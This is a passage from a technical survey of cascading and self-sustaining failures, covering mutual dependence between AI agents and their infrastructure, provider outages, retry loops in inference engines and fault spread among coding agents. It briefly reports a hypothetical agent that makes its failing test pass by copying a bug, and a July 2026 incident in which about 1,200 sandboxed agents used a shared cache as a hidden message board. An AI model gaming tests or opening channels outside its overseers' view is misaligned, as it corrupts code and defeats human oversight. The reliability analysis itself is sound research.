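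This is good evidence that local conditions slowed the repairs, but weaker evidence that the roads were responsible, because floodwater may also have caused worse damage to the electrical equipment near them. Delays near flooded roads were minor in central Houston but severe around Beaumont.

### Slow recovery or hysteresis

The outage data show slow recovery. To get hysteresis from them, Danziger and Barabási use a model in which two networks repair each other. Let R be the rate at which crews repair a failed node when the other network is intact, divided by the rate at which working nodes fail. If a share S of the other network is in its giant component, the ratio falls to

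r = R[1 − α(1 − S)],

where α is the share of repair capacity that needs the other network. Failures and repairs balance when a fraction r/(1 + r) of the nodes is undamaged.

For two random networks with an average degree of 4, this gives the following thresholds:

| Share of repair capacity that needs the other network (α) | Collapses when R falls below | Recovers when R rises above |
|---|---|---|
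| 0.8 | 1.55 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 2.01 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 2.48 | Never |

The collapsed state persists because a network with fewer than a quarter of its nodes undamaged has no giant component, so it cannot support repairs in the other network. Only the share of repair capacity that doesn't need this support, 1 − α, still works. If α is below about 0.73, that share is large enough to remove the gap between the two thresholds.

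Danziger and Barabási found that α = 1 reproduced the shape of the slowdown in the outage data and lower values did not. But this fit covers grids that were damaged and still working. They present no evidence of a grid that stayed down because its repairs had stalled. Full dependence is also unlikely to hold in an extreme emergency, when crews can use generators, radios and helicopters.

Black start is better evidence of hysteresis. Shortly before the 2003 collapse, the Italian grid was running normally, and an hour later it was dark, although most of its equipment was intact. Six lines to France and Switzerland were back in service by 05:16, but restoring half of the load took nearly five more hours. With the same plants and lines, the grid could be either running or blacked out, depending on what had happened before. This bistability has the cause that Min and Goh describe, since the plants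 and the grid each need the other to be running.

Restarting the dead grids required self-starting plants or a supply from abroad, neither of which is needed in normal operation. Operators did not have to rebuild more lines than they had lost. The restoration times do not measure the gap between the two thresholds, because they include slow manual work, such as more than 3,600 switching operations in Italy. Measuring the gap would require comparing the smallest set of plants and lines from which a grid can restart with the smallest set on which it can keep running.

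## Do AI agents and their infrastructure depend on each other?

Power plants and the grid need each other to restart. AI agents need data centres, networks and AI models, but it is less clear whether those systems also need the agents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI failures could lead to catastrophe, cautions that applying the theory of mutual collapse to infrastructure requires evidence of actual dependencies and protective measures.

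### Mapping the model onto agents

The model has two networks, one of infrastructure components and one of agents.

| Part of the model | Infrastructure | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Node | A data centre, model service, monitoring tool or deployment system | One agent with a task |
| Working | Handles requests correctly and on time | Completes its task |
| Connectivity link | A network route that another route could replace | A handover of work that another agent could take |
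| Dependency link | The need for an agent to operate or repair the component | The need for a particular model, cloud region or tool |

A model service is the set of servers that run an AI model and process agents' requests. A deployment system is the software that installs new code on servers.

Other researchers model these dependencies differently. In *Recursive Governance* (2026), the nodes are agents, and a directed link means that one agent uses another's output or calls it as a tool. The graph must have no loops, so that the agents can run in a well-defined order. This assumption rules out mutual dependence, so failures can pass only downstream. In *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025) use a stack of eleven layers, from hardware and power at the bottom to agents at the top. They argue that failures can pass in both directions but are more likely to move up, because the upper layers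 need the lower ones. They do not measure this.

The percolation model fits agents poorly in some respects. A node in the model works only if it belongs to the giant component, but a coding agent can finish its task without contact with any other agent. Losing some of these agents does not cut off the rest, so the connectivity step of the cascade does not apply to them. Teams of agents that pass work to one another are an exception.

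The dependency links differ too. Each node in Buldyrev and colleagues' model has exactly one partner, whereas one AI model service supports a very large number of agents. A node in their model also fails as soon as its partner fails, but a server that needs an agent for repairs keeps running after the agent stops, until something breaks.

### One-way dependence

Suppose 100 agents use three model providers, with 50 on A, 30 on B and 20 on C. If A fails, its 50 agents stop at once. The other 50 continue, because they need neither A nor A's agents. When A returns, the stopped agents can work again, although some may have lost unfinished tasks.

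The agents that rely on A stop suddenly when A does, but this is not a discontinuous transition in the percolation-theory sense. No accumulation of small losses precedes it, and only those agents are affected. There is no hysteresis, since the agents can run whenever A does.

An outage at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, followed this pattern. According to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), errors began at 09:50 UTC and affected Claude's website, its programming interface and the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic had identified the cause by 09:58 and deployed a fix by 10:08. According to the monitoring site, service was normal again at 11:08, 78 minutes after the errors began.

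### Mutual dependence

Now suppose an agent operates the provider's deployment system and itself runs on the provider's model service. A faulty update stops the model service.

1. The agent stops, because it has no model.
2. The deployment system is intact, but nothing operates it.
3. Engineers have a correct version of the software but cannot install it.

The outage continues even though nothing is physically broken and everyone knows the cause. It ends if someone can operate the deployment system by hand. The manual controls do the same job as a self-starting power plant in a black start.

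A calculation shows when such a loop also causes an abrupt collapse. It adapts Danziger and Barabási's model of networks that repair each other to a provider with many identical components. As in their model, R is the normal repair rate divided by the failure rate. Agents provide a share α of the repair capacity and people provide the rest. If a share s of the agents can still work, the working share w of the components satisfies

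w = R(1 − w)(1 − α + αs).

Mutual dependence alone does not produce a jump. If each agent needs one working component, s equals w and the decline is gradual for every α. Even if agents do all the repairs, w = 1 − 1/R, which falls smoothly to zero as R falls to 1.

The result changes if each agent needs two working components at once, such as a model service and a store of system logs. If these fail independently, s = w². With α = 1, the equation becomes

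w(1 − w) = 1/R,

which has no solution when R is below 4. At that point w drops from one half to zero. A jump requires α to exceed 27/28, or 96.4%.

| Repair capacity that needs agents (α) | Collapses when R falls below | Recovers when R rises above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | No jump | No jump |
| 98% | 3.75 | 4.24 |
| 99% | 3.88 | 5.63 |
| 100% | 4.00 | Never |

The manual share, 1 − α, has the same effect as ρ, the share of source nodes in Min and Goh's model. When the manual share is small, the recovery threshold is roughly 1/(2√(1 − α)), which is their expression with 1 − α in place of ρ.

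Real systems are probably far from these thresholds. If a component runs for 1,000 hours between faults and a repair takes one hour, R is 1,000, so ordinary wear would not bring the system down. But with no manual repair, the system could not recover if a single event stopped more than 99.9% of the components. With 1% manual capacity, it would always recover eventually, but the first repairs would take about 100 times as long as usual. In this example, the main danger is a near-total outage caused by something other than ordinary wear, followed by a restart that needs agents.

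### Five conditions

Several conditions have to hold for either of the theory's results to apply to agents and their infrastructure, and these conditions do not all bear on the same claim.

| Condition | Abrupt collapse | Hard recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence in both directions | Needed while the system is running | Needed only for repair or restart |
| A large dependent share | Needed, because the decline is gradual below a critical share | Widens the gap between the two thresholds |
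| Function that needs support from other working nodes | Needed | Lets the collapsed state persist |
| Few backups or manual fallbacks | Raises the dependent share | Needed, because a fallback can restart the system |
| Repair that relies on what has failed | Can contribute | The direct cause |

The critical share depends on the system. It is 50% for two random networks with an average degree of 4 and 96.4% in the repair example.

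### Provider concentration and outages

Agents depend on a small number of providers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of deployments rely on three model providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing, storage and networking that agents run on. These figures are market shares, and Trout and colleagues note that nobody systematically tracks what percentage of deployed agents rely on the same providers or tools.

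Outages are common. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of incidents at 30 AI, cloud and software providers from January 2025 to October 2026. In the registry, 17 model developers had 709 disruptions that affected software developers and lasted between one hour and one day. During 14% of the hours Wu studied, at least one of the 17 was having such a disruption.

Wu also studied operators of automated trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain, who rely on AI for programming. Ethereum publicly records both new programs and trades. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of operators releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level (95% confidence interval 49% to 92%). It was 66% two days after the disruption and 123% three days after, although the rebound could be due to chance. Over the four days, the total was about 15% below normal.

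Programs already in use kept trading during outages. In hours when any of the 17 developers had an outage, the most common type of trade, which profits from price differences between exchanges, ran at 99% of its usual rate. Wu explains that these programs must act within milliseconds, while a request to an AI model takes seconds, so AI can help write the programs but cannot take part in each trade.

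These programs are ordinary software, so the result does not show how AI agents behave in an outage. It is more informative about how infrastructure depends on AI. If AI writes the code that runs a data centre, an AI outage delays the next version of that code but does not stop the current one. The infrastructure would need AI for changes and repairs but not to keep running, so this dependence matters more for recovery than for collapse.

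### Whether agents can switch providers

An agent that can switch to a second provider no longer depends on the first. Trout and colleagues report that most application developers have a backup ready from another provider. They also say that each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, so a flaw in one family need not affect the others. The outage of 23 November is a counterexample to this claim about model families, because Anthropic reported errors in five named models and others at the same time.

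The value of a backup provider depends on how often it fails at the same time as the main one. Over 22 months, Wu's registry lists 838 hours of disruption at Anthropic and 887 at OpenAI, each about 5% of the period. These totals include partial faults but leave out incidents shorter than an hour. If the two companies failed independently, their disruptions would have overlapped for only about 46 hours.

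Outages at different model developers may not be independent. If two developers rent capacity from the same cloud company, a single fault can stop both. Wu attributes 27% of developers' disruptions with a stated cause to the cloud services they use, but this figure is uncertain because 95% of status reports omit the cause.

A backup also needs enough spare capacity. In the earlier example, B serves 30 agents. If it can serve at most 60 and A's 50 agents all switch to it, B has 80 to serve and may fail too, much as a power line can overload when a parallel line disconnects. The software that switches agents between providers can also fail. *FailureAtlas* (2026) traces some faults in systems that route requests between providers to an outage at one of those providers.

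### How far providers rely on agents

The best evidence that infrastructure also depends on AI agents comes from Anthropic, which uses its own model to maintain its services. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes Claude as the first responder when the company's systems for building and testing software fail. In one case, about 44 tests on a new service had stopped running. Claude found that they had disappeared that morning, when a software setting was switched on.

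Alex Palcuie works on the team that keeps Claude running. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk published in August 2026, Palcuie describes a habit, since about January, of asking Claude before checking the monitoring dashboards. On New Year's Eve, when Claude Opus 4.5 was returning more and more errors, Palcuie asked Claude Code to investigate. It traced the errors to about 200 accounts, all sending exactly 22 images, then found about 4,000 accounts created in the same way. Without Claude Code, Palcuie would have treated the errors as an ordinary bug and missed the fraud.

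In that incident, Claude was still available to investigate a fault in Claude. A partial outage may leave enough of a service running for the agents that repair it to keep working, and only a near-total outage stops them. The conference's description of Palcuie's job includes having to "fix Claude without Claude when it goes down".

Anthropic can still do this because people remain in charge of repairs. Palcuie says Claude does not fix the company's incidents. One recurring fault destroys a store of intermediate results that saves the model from processing the same text repeatedly. The servers then redo that work, and the number of requests appears to double. Claude repeatedly mistook this for a rise in demand and recommended more servers. Palcuie had corrected it six or seven times.

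However, people's ability to step in could weaken. Palcuie worries that engineers will lose skills if AI handles the routine incidents from which they learn. In *AI in SRE*, Google engineers Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues argue that human code review cannot keep pace with the volume of code that AI produces. A company could therefore lose its manual fallback without deciding to, and might discover the loss only during a major outage.

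At least one provider uses agents for repairs, but the evidence does not show what share of repairs would be impossible without them. Palcuie's account suggests this share is well below the 96.4% in the repair example. A provider can lower the share by keeping a competitor's model ready, or a copy of its own model on separate servers.

If agents controlled the power grid, they would create a larger loop, because the data centres they run on need electricity. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, explore a hypothetical smart grid run by interacting agents and warn that a mistake could cause a widespread blackout. Their study is not evidence that operators have given agents this control. If agents do not control the grid, the dependence runs only one way, from agents to data centres to power plants.

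### When repair tools fail with the network

The Facebook outage of 4 October 2021 shows what happens when repair relies on the system that has failed, although it did not involve AI agents. Facebook (2021) explains that engineers often take part of its backbone, the network that links its data centres, offline for maintenance. During one such job, a command meant to check the backbone's capacity disconnected all of it. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but failed to because of a bug. Experts interviewed by Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, did not consider this bug the main contributor to the outage.

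Facebook's engineers would normally have made repairs over the network, but the main network was down, and so was the separate one kept for reaching equipment in emergencies. The company had to send people to the data centres, where security measures slowed them down by making the buildings difficult to enter and the equipment hard to modify even on site. According to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), the outage lasted about six hours and its cause also affected internal tools.

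The outage meets the last of the five conditions and, for a few hours, the one on fallbacks. Like a black start, the restart required something that normal operation did not, in this case people on site. The separate emergency network turned out not to be an independent backup. One command disconnected everything, so the collapse was not a cascade of many small failures.

An AI provider could end up in the same position if its engineers relied on agents to find faults, write fixes and install them. Facebook's engineers could still do the work once they reached the equipment, but engineers who had lost the necessary skills would face a longer delay even with full access.

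### The case for concern

Nagaraj and Lee argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) that financial stability relies on different institutions making different mistakes at different times. If many agents use the same model, a single fault becomes a shock to all of them. Nagaraj and Lee work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity.

Suppose each of 1,000 agents is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that half of them are down at once is practically zero. If they also share a model that is down 1% of the time, all of them stop together 1% of the time, and adding more agents does not reduce this figure. Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this result and conclude that monitoring cannot remove the shared risk, and that regulators should limit dependence on any single model before problems occur.

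They analyse contagion between agents separately. In that analysis, a percolation threshold determines whether a fault spreads, and dividing the agents into separate groups can help contain it. Their numerical values are illustrative, and they describe calibration with real data as an open problem.

Insurers worry about losses that hit many customers at once. Trout and colleagues separate three sources of such losses: single points of failure, such as a cloud company; shared triggers, such as a court ruling; and systemic risks that arise when agents interact. They warn that a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars, partly because insurers would suddenly withdraw cover, which would slow investment and the adoption of AI. This feedback loop runs through the economy, not through a technical dependence of servers on agents. The lead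 author works for a company that develops a safety standard for AI agents, so has a commercial interest in demand for such standards.

Regulators face a difficulty because nobody sees the whole system. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that a model's developer knows its weaknesses and the customers know how they will use it, but neither knows both. They argue that supervision after the fact becomes ineffective when AI acts autonomously. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study commissioned by the Australian government, add that once agents interact across organisations, no single organisation can apply all the necessary controls. Both problems make it harder to list the dependencies an engineer would need to know to predict a cascade.

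### The case for ordinary common-cause failure

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables many components directly, as when a power cut closes every shop on a street. The shops do not cause one another to close, and they can reopen when the power returns. Most of the evidence on AI outages fits this description. Many agents stop because they share a provider, and no study has shown that the provider is then damaged because they stopped.

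The works that raise the concern largely support this interpretation. Nagaraj and Lee treat an accidental event, such as a faulty update, as a common shock. Trout and colleagues list model providers and cloud companies as single points of failure and use "systemic" only for interactions between agents. They report that failures from such interactions have so far been short-lived and have not caused catastrophic losses.

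A hospital or bank that stops for six hours suffers the same loss whether the outage had a common cause or involved a feedback loop, but the remedies differ. Using several providers reduces the damage from a common cause, as long as those providers do not share a cloud company. It does less to help a provider that cannot restart its own service without agents. That provider needs people who can restart the service themselves, or tools that don't depend on it.

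The main weakness in the case for a common cause is the lack of data. Few status reports give a cause, and providers have little reason to publish how much their repairs rely on their own models. Researchers could test for mutual dependence by comparing repair times. If providers need their agents for repairs, outages that also disable those agents should last longer than otherwise similar ones. Danziger and Barabási made a similar comparison for power cuts near flooded roads. Wu's registry provides the times of thousands of incidents, but researchers would also need to know which tools the repair teams had lost. A provider could test its own dependence more directly by practising a full restart with its agents switched off.

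## Failures that outlast their cause in cloud services and agent systems

Recovery can stall even if infrastructure does not depend on agents. A service can stay overloaded after the original fault is gone, and a fault that one agent introduces can persist in other agents' work after someone repairs the original. Both can happen without two interdependent networks, so the five conditions for mutual collapse do not have to hold.

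### A retry loop by hand

A metastable failure is a computing-system outage that sustains itself after its trigger is gone. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, studied such failures at cloud companies and smaller firms. Their slides include an example of a service that receives 700 requests a second and can handle 1,000.

1. Another program on the same machines takes up some of the capacity, which falls to 600.
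2. Requests now take longer than clients are prepared to wait. Clients give up and send their requests again, and the load doubles to 1,400.
3. The other program stops and capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so the overload continues.

The loop continues because the service spends its time on requests whose senders have already given up. Unanswered requests form a queue, and eventually the wait exceeds the clients' time limit. Clients then send almost every request twice, even though the service is working at full speed. If it answered 1,000 of the 1,400 requests in time, only about 200 clients a second would need to retry, and the load would fall to 900 requests a second, which is within capacity.

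With these numbers, a service that is running normally fails only when its capacity drops below 700 requests a second, because it has no retries to handle. After a failure, retries double the load to 1,400, so the service recovers only when its capacity rises above that. Operators can also restore the service by reducing the load. If its capacity is 1,000, they have to cut new requests to below 500 a second, because each one arrives twice. Once the queue has cleared, clients stop retrying and the load can return to 700. The superconducting films recovered in a similar way when experimenters temporarily lowered the current.

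At any load between 500 and 1,000 requests a second, the service can be either working or overloaded. This is the same bistability as in coupled networks with few sources, but here one server and its clients are enough. Allowing more retries widens the gap:

| Times a client sends each request before giving up | Capacity needed to recover, at a load of 700 | Load at which the service recovers, at a capacity of 1,000 |
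|---|---|---|
| 1 (no retries) | 700 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,400 | 500 |
| 3 | 2,100 | 333 |
| 4 | 2,800 | 250 |

Huang and colleagues prove a general version of the result in the last column. No temporary trigger can cause a metastable failure if the normal load is below the normal capacity divided by the largest possible amplification, but no load is safe if clients retry without limit.

Most operators run above the safe load because it is cheaper. Suppose a database can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache (a fast store of recent answers) that serves 90% of requests, the service can handle 3,000. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests go to the database, which becomes too slow to refill the cache. The load then has to fall to about 300, a tenth of its normal level, before the cache can fill again. This mutual dependence between cache and database creates a deadlock similar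 to the one that grid operators face in a black start.

### Evidence from outages and experiments

Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures. Another case from Twitter, where some of the researchers worked, brought the total to 22 failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of the 21. Engineers' errors, such as faulty updates, triggered about 45% of them, and load spikes about 35%. The outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. Operators had to reduce the load to end more than half of the outages.

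The survey cannot show what proportion of all outages are metastable, because the team looked for reports with signs of a self-sustaining overload. Many reports also lacked detail, and the team marked some cases as only plausible. However, the team attributes at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the previous decade to metastable failures.

Their experiments provide more direct evidence. In one, a database on three servers handled 6,200 requests a second, and clients retried up to four times after waiting three seconds. The team then briefly cut the main server's processing power:

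| Cut in processing power | Duration | Load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | Normal | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | Normal | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | Normal | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 30% lower | Recovered |

In the second run, the database completed only about 600 requests a second after the trigger ended, while clients attempted up to 20,000. The first two runs ended in different states at the same load and capacity, which demonstrates bistability. The team did not measure how far the load had to fall for the database to recover, so the gap between the collapse and recovery loads is unknown for this experiment.

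In the Twitter case, lowering the load did not fully restore the service. Requests began to fail during a test at peak load. Operators reduced the load to more than 20% below its level before the peak, but the success rate was still falling. It stopped falling only once they had cut the load far enough, and it stayed below the service's target until they restarted the service. The cause was a feedback loop involving garbage collection, in which a program frees memory it no longer needs. A longer queue left more data in memory, which slowed garbage collection and so lengthened the queue. The team reproduced the loop in a small program by raising the request rate and then lowering it. The queue showed hysteresis, staying long as the rate fell.

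### How long is permanent?

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) defines metastable failures mathematically. In its main example, a server can handle 10 requests a second on average and receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for a response and retry up to three times. A temporary load spike fills the queue to about 100 requests, so a new request waits about ten seconds, slightly longer than clients accept.

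Without retries, such a queue would shrink by 0.5 requests a second and clear in about 200 seconds, but with retries it was still full 600 seconds after the spike. The team describes the system by the length of the queue and the number of requests waiting to be retried, and calculates how likely each is to rise or fall. When both are small, the system is most likely to move towards an empty queue. Beyond a critical queue length, it is most likely to move towards more retries.

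Under this definition, a group of states is metastable if the system settles into it quickly but takes much longer to leave. Chance will eventually bring the system out of a collapsed state, just as Majdandzic and colleagues' small networks recovered spontaneously. In the server example, the expected recovery time rises steeply once the queue can hold more than about 75 requests.

In simulations, reducing arrivals from 9.5 to 8 requests a second restored the service quickly. Huang and colleagues' rule guarantees safety only below 2.5 a second, because it covers the worst case, in which clients use all their retries and send every request four times. With a queue of about 100, many requests still succeed in time, which may be why a much smaller reduction was enough.

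In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that overload is only a symptom. They define a metastable fault as a cycle in which components that would each settle down alone keep disturbing one another. For example, clients retry to get their answers, which lengthens the server's queue. The server works through the queue, which delays new requests and causes more retries. The fault becomes a failure when the system keeps scheduling the disturbing actions ahead of the stabilising ones.

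Their definition includes failures without overload, such as one on a large gaming platform that made the number of active servers oscillate. The definition also leads to remedies other than reducing the load, which in their view treats the symptom and leaves the cycle in place for the next trigger. In their model of a retry storm, making clients wait longer after each failed attempt eliminates the failure. Having the server handle new requests before retries also works, without the extra delay.

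The revised definition is closer than the earlier one to mutual dependence, because it requires components that affect each other. But two components are enough to meet it, and the network doesn't have to fragment, so the definition doesn't involve percolation.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, a software fault cut off access to Amazon's DynamoDB database service in the Northern Virginia region. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), two automated programs interfered with each other and deleted the addresses that other systems used to reach the database. Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 the next morning, Pacific time, about two and a half hours after the fault began.

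One system that relied on DynamoDB manages the physical servers behind EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines. For each server, it holds a lease, which is a time-limited record that it must keep renewing. Without the database, leases gradually expired. Virtual machines already running continued, but customers could not start new ones.

When the database returned, the manager tried to renew the leases on a very large number of servers at once. The work took so long that attempts timed out, and the manager queued them again. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for it and tried several remedies. At 4:14, they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's machines, which cleared the queues. By 5:28, the manager had leases on all the servers again.

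The subsystem therefore stayed congested for nearly two hours after the first fault was gone, until engineers intervened. It had held the same leases without trouble before the outage. This fits a metastable failure sustained by retries, but the thresholds are unknown because AWS gives no figures for load or capacity.

Later delays had other causes. A separate system that sent network settings to the new virtual machines had a backlog, which took until 10:36 to clear. Such a backlog shrinks as long as the system works faster than new tasks arrive. The health checks on Amazon's load balancers, which distribute traffic between servers, behaved more like the oscillations that Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe. The checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment alternately failed and passed. It was repeatedly taken out of service and put back, which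 overloaded the checking system. At 9:36, engineers switched off the automatic removal of capacity.

### What is known about retries in AI services

Retry loops can form in AI services because requests are slow and use a lot of compute, and clients often retry automatically. There is much less evidence about how often these loops occur.

Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, classified 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs AI models. About 60% originated in the inference engine, the software that executes a model. Timeouts made up 40% of those, or about a quarter of all incidents. In 96% of cases, the incident affected only one endpoint, the address through which customers reach a deployed model.

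In 48% of the incidents, engineers only monitored the situation because the fault was temporary or corrected itself. These faults were probably not metastable, or at least did not last long. It is unclear whether the other incidents were metastable, because the causes that engineers recorded do not include retries. In one case study, customers received timeout errors for long requests that the servers later completed, which is the kind of wasted work that feeds a retry loop.

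Figures on agents' behaviour are harder to interpret. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) repeats a figure from Datadog, which sells monitoring software, that 5% of calls to language models return errors, but this does not measure how many failed calls agents retry. *FailureAtlas* describes a retry storm in which many agents retry at the same fixed interval during an outage. Its evidence comes from stress tests and a simulation of 100 simultaneous requests to a provider that accepts 15 a minute. At that rate, the requests would take almost seven minutes even without retries.

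*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) used four synthetic programming tasks to measure what models choose to do after a tool call times out. When the instructions left it unclear what a status check would guarantee, two of the models chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often if "retry" came first in the list of options. An ordinary client has a fixed limit on retries, but an agent's retry rate can depend on the wording of its instructions. None of these works measures how much traffic deployed agents add by retrying.

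### A retry loop in a language-model engine

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, tested whether retries alone can keep an AI model unavailable. They ran small open models on a single processor with vLLM, an open-source inference engine. An artificial client sent calls at 60% of the engine's capacity, except during a 107-second burst at 2.7 times capacity. The client gave up on each attempt after 120 seconds and retried up to three times.

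With retries switched off, all three models recovered within nine minutes of the burst. With retries on, none of the calls made in the 12 minutes after the burst received an answer. Four attempts per call raised the load from 60% to 240%. In the main model, the engine was completing work at more than 95% of capacity, but it finished each answer after the client had stopped waiting.

Whether the loop started depended on the backlog compared with the client's patience. A burst at 2.7 times capacity adds 1.7 seconds of unfinished work per second, or about 182 seconds in total. Zhang and Wang also tried smaller bursts:

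| Burst, as a multiple of capacity | Backlog at the end of the burst | Models that recovered with retries on |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 54 seconds | 3 of 3 |
| 2.0 | 107 seconds | 2 of 3 |
| 2.7 | 182 seconds | 0 of 3 |

Each result comes from one run. All three models recovered from every burst when retries were off.

Cancelling work as soon as a client gave up raised the share of answered calls to between 13% and 38% but did not restore service in any run. A retry joined the back of the queue and typically reached the engine less than half a second before its deadline. The engine began reading the prompt, but then the client gave up and its next retry went to the back of the queue.

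Two other controls worked. One limited retries to 10% of first attempts, which restored service but left about half of the burst's calls unanswered in the main model. The other attached each retry to the work already under way for the same call, so every call got an answer, though some came late. This method failed when combined with immediate cancellation, which left no work to attach a retry to.

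The engine handled a load of 60% of its capacity before the burst but failed at the same load afterwards, so it had two possible states under the same conditions. Zhang and Wang did not lower the load to find the level at which the engine would recover. Without cancellation, that level should lie between 25% of capacity, where the engine can handle four attempts at every call, and 60%, where it kept failing.

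The client kept sending new calls whether or not earlier ones had been answered, whereas a real agent often waits for an answer before its next step. If 1,000 agents each have one call open at a time and the engine drops abandoned work, the queue can never exceed 1,000 calls. An engine that completes ten calls a second clears that queue in 100 seconds, within a 120-second deadline, so no loop can start. With 2,000 agents, the wait could reach 200 seconds and a loop becomes possible. The risk therefore depends on how many agents share an engine, so the concentration of agents on a few providers matters here too.

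### Faults that survive the repair of their origin

A retry loop leaves the software intact, and clearing the queue restores service. Agents that write code can spread longer-lasting faults. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) gives a hypothetical example.

1. An agent rewrites a function that decides which days belong to a billing period. By mistake, the new version leaves out the last day.
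2. A second agent is adding a function to the same file that counts the days in a period. It updates its copy of the code, and its test now fails because the two functions disagree.
3. The second agent makes the test pass by leaving out the last day as well.
4. An engineer finds the first mistake and reverses it. The second function still counts 30 days in March.

The fault now exists in two places, and a third agent could copy it from the second. If the second agent had not changed its own code, its test would have passed again after the repair. The failure would then have had a common cause, as when agents stop because their provider has stopped.

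Russo calculates when such copying would sustain itself. Two code changes are in contention if they are open at the same time and modify a common file. Let q be the probability that a fault crosses from one such change to another. For this to happen, the second change must take in the faulty code, build the fault into its own content, and pass review. Let κ be the average number of further changes in contention with one that a fault has just reached. Each affected change then passes the fault to

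R = qκ

others on average. This is the branching factor of the earlier cascade models, and spread sustains itself when R exceeds 1. The threshold is therefore q = 1/κ. Below it, a simplified cascade affects 1/(1 − R) changes on average, including the first, which gives two changes at R = 0.5 and ten at R = 0.9.

For random graphs with a Poisson degree distribution, κ equals the average degree k, so the threshold is 1/k, as in a single network. Hubs raise κ because a fault spreading along links is more likely to reach them. If ten changes form a ring, each has two links and κ is 1. If one large change instead overlaps with nine others that do not overlap with each other, the average number of links falls to 1.8 but κ rises to 4. In a large random network with the same degree distribution as this second example, the threshold is 25%.

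Russo applied the formula to 33,105 changes that coding agents submitted to 2,731 public code repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. Most repositories had no changes in contention, but 13 had thresholds below 5%, and these contained 42.5% of all the changes. In a random network with the same numbers of links as these repositories, a fault with a 5% chance of crossing each link would keep spreading. A single coding product wrote 96% of the changes in these 13 repositories, so the result largely describes how people used that product.

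These figures measure only the opportunity for spread, because nobody knows q. Russo tried to estimate it by replaying 20 pairs of past changes with a deliberate fault, but none gave a valid trial, since a recorded change cannot react to a fault as an agent would. The figures may also overstate the opportunity, because some changes had links to hundreds of others over the seven months, but no repository had more than 139 changes open at once. In the repository with the lowest threshold, 0.35%, almost all contention involved documentation and files that control automated tests, which may transmit faults less often than code does. When Russo counted only code files, the threshold stayed below 5% in ten of the 13 repositories.

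Some links could also be missing. Russo cites an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a shared software cache as a message board, a channel that a map based on shared files would miss.

The model describes percolation on a single network, so as q passes the threshold, the share of changes that a fault can reach rises smoothly from zero, without an abrupt collapse. The model also doesn't predict hysteresis. Lowering q below the threshold stops further spread but leaves the existing copies in place, and someone has to find and repair each one. This takes more work than fixing the original fault, but every repair helps, and the repository has no collapsed state to fall back into.

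### Errors and conventions in groups of agents

Agents that exchange messages can also pass on false claims. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a group a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, and counted how many agents came to rely on it. They tested six software frameworks for running groups of agents. In five, the error reached every agent, even though some groups included a reviewer.

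In two frameworks where a central agent directs the others, an error that began with the central agent reached all agents, while one that began with a subordinate reached 16% of agents in one framework and 10% in the other.

Xie and colleagues also derive a threshold. Let β be the probability that an agent adopts an error from another whose output it reads, and δ the probability that it drops the error in a given round. An error grows at first if

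βρ(A) > δ,

where ρ(A), the spectral radius, measures how strongly the pattern of links amplifies a signal. It is 4 for five agents that all read one another. In such a decentralised group, the fitted values were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, far above the threshold. The fitted δ was close to zero in every arrangement, so the experiments did not test what happens near the threshold or below it. The criterion also fails for one-way chains. If messages only move forward, ρ(A) is zero, yet an error can still pass from each agent to the next, as it did in the two frameworks that work this way.

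The error sometimes spread to most agents within two or three steps. That is a fast rise over time, not a discontinuous transition.

The team also claims that a group becomes harder to correct the longer an error persists, an effect they call "consensus inertia". When they intervened at the second step, the error had affected 1.0 rounds of work on average, compared with 3.9 at the sixth. This shows that faulty work accumulates over time, but not that agents resist correction, because the number would rise even if one message could correct them all.

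*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of two stable states. The team simulated agents that met in pairs and tried to choose the same word from two options. Each agent chose its word by rules that earlier researchers had extracted from one of four language models. The team started with 10,000 agents that agreed on one word and added a minority that always used the other. They looked for the smallest minority that would convert the population in at least half of the runs.

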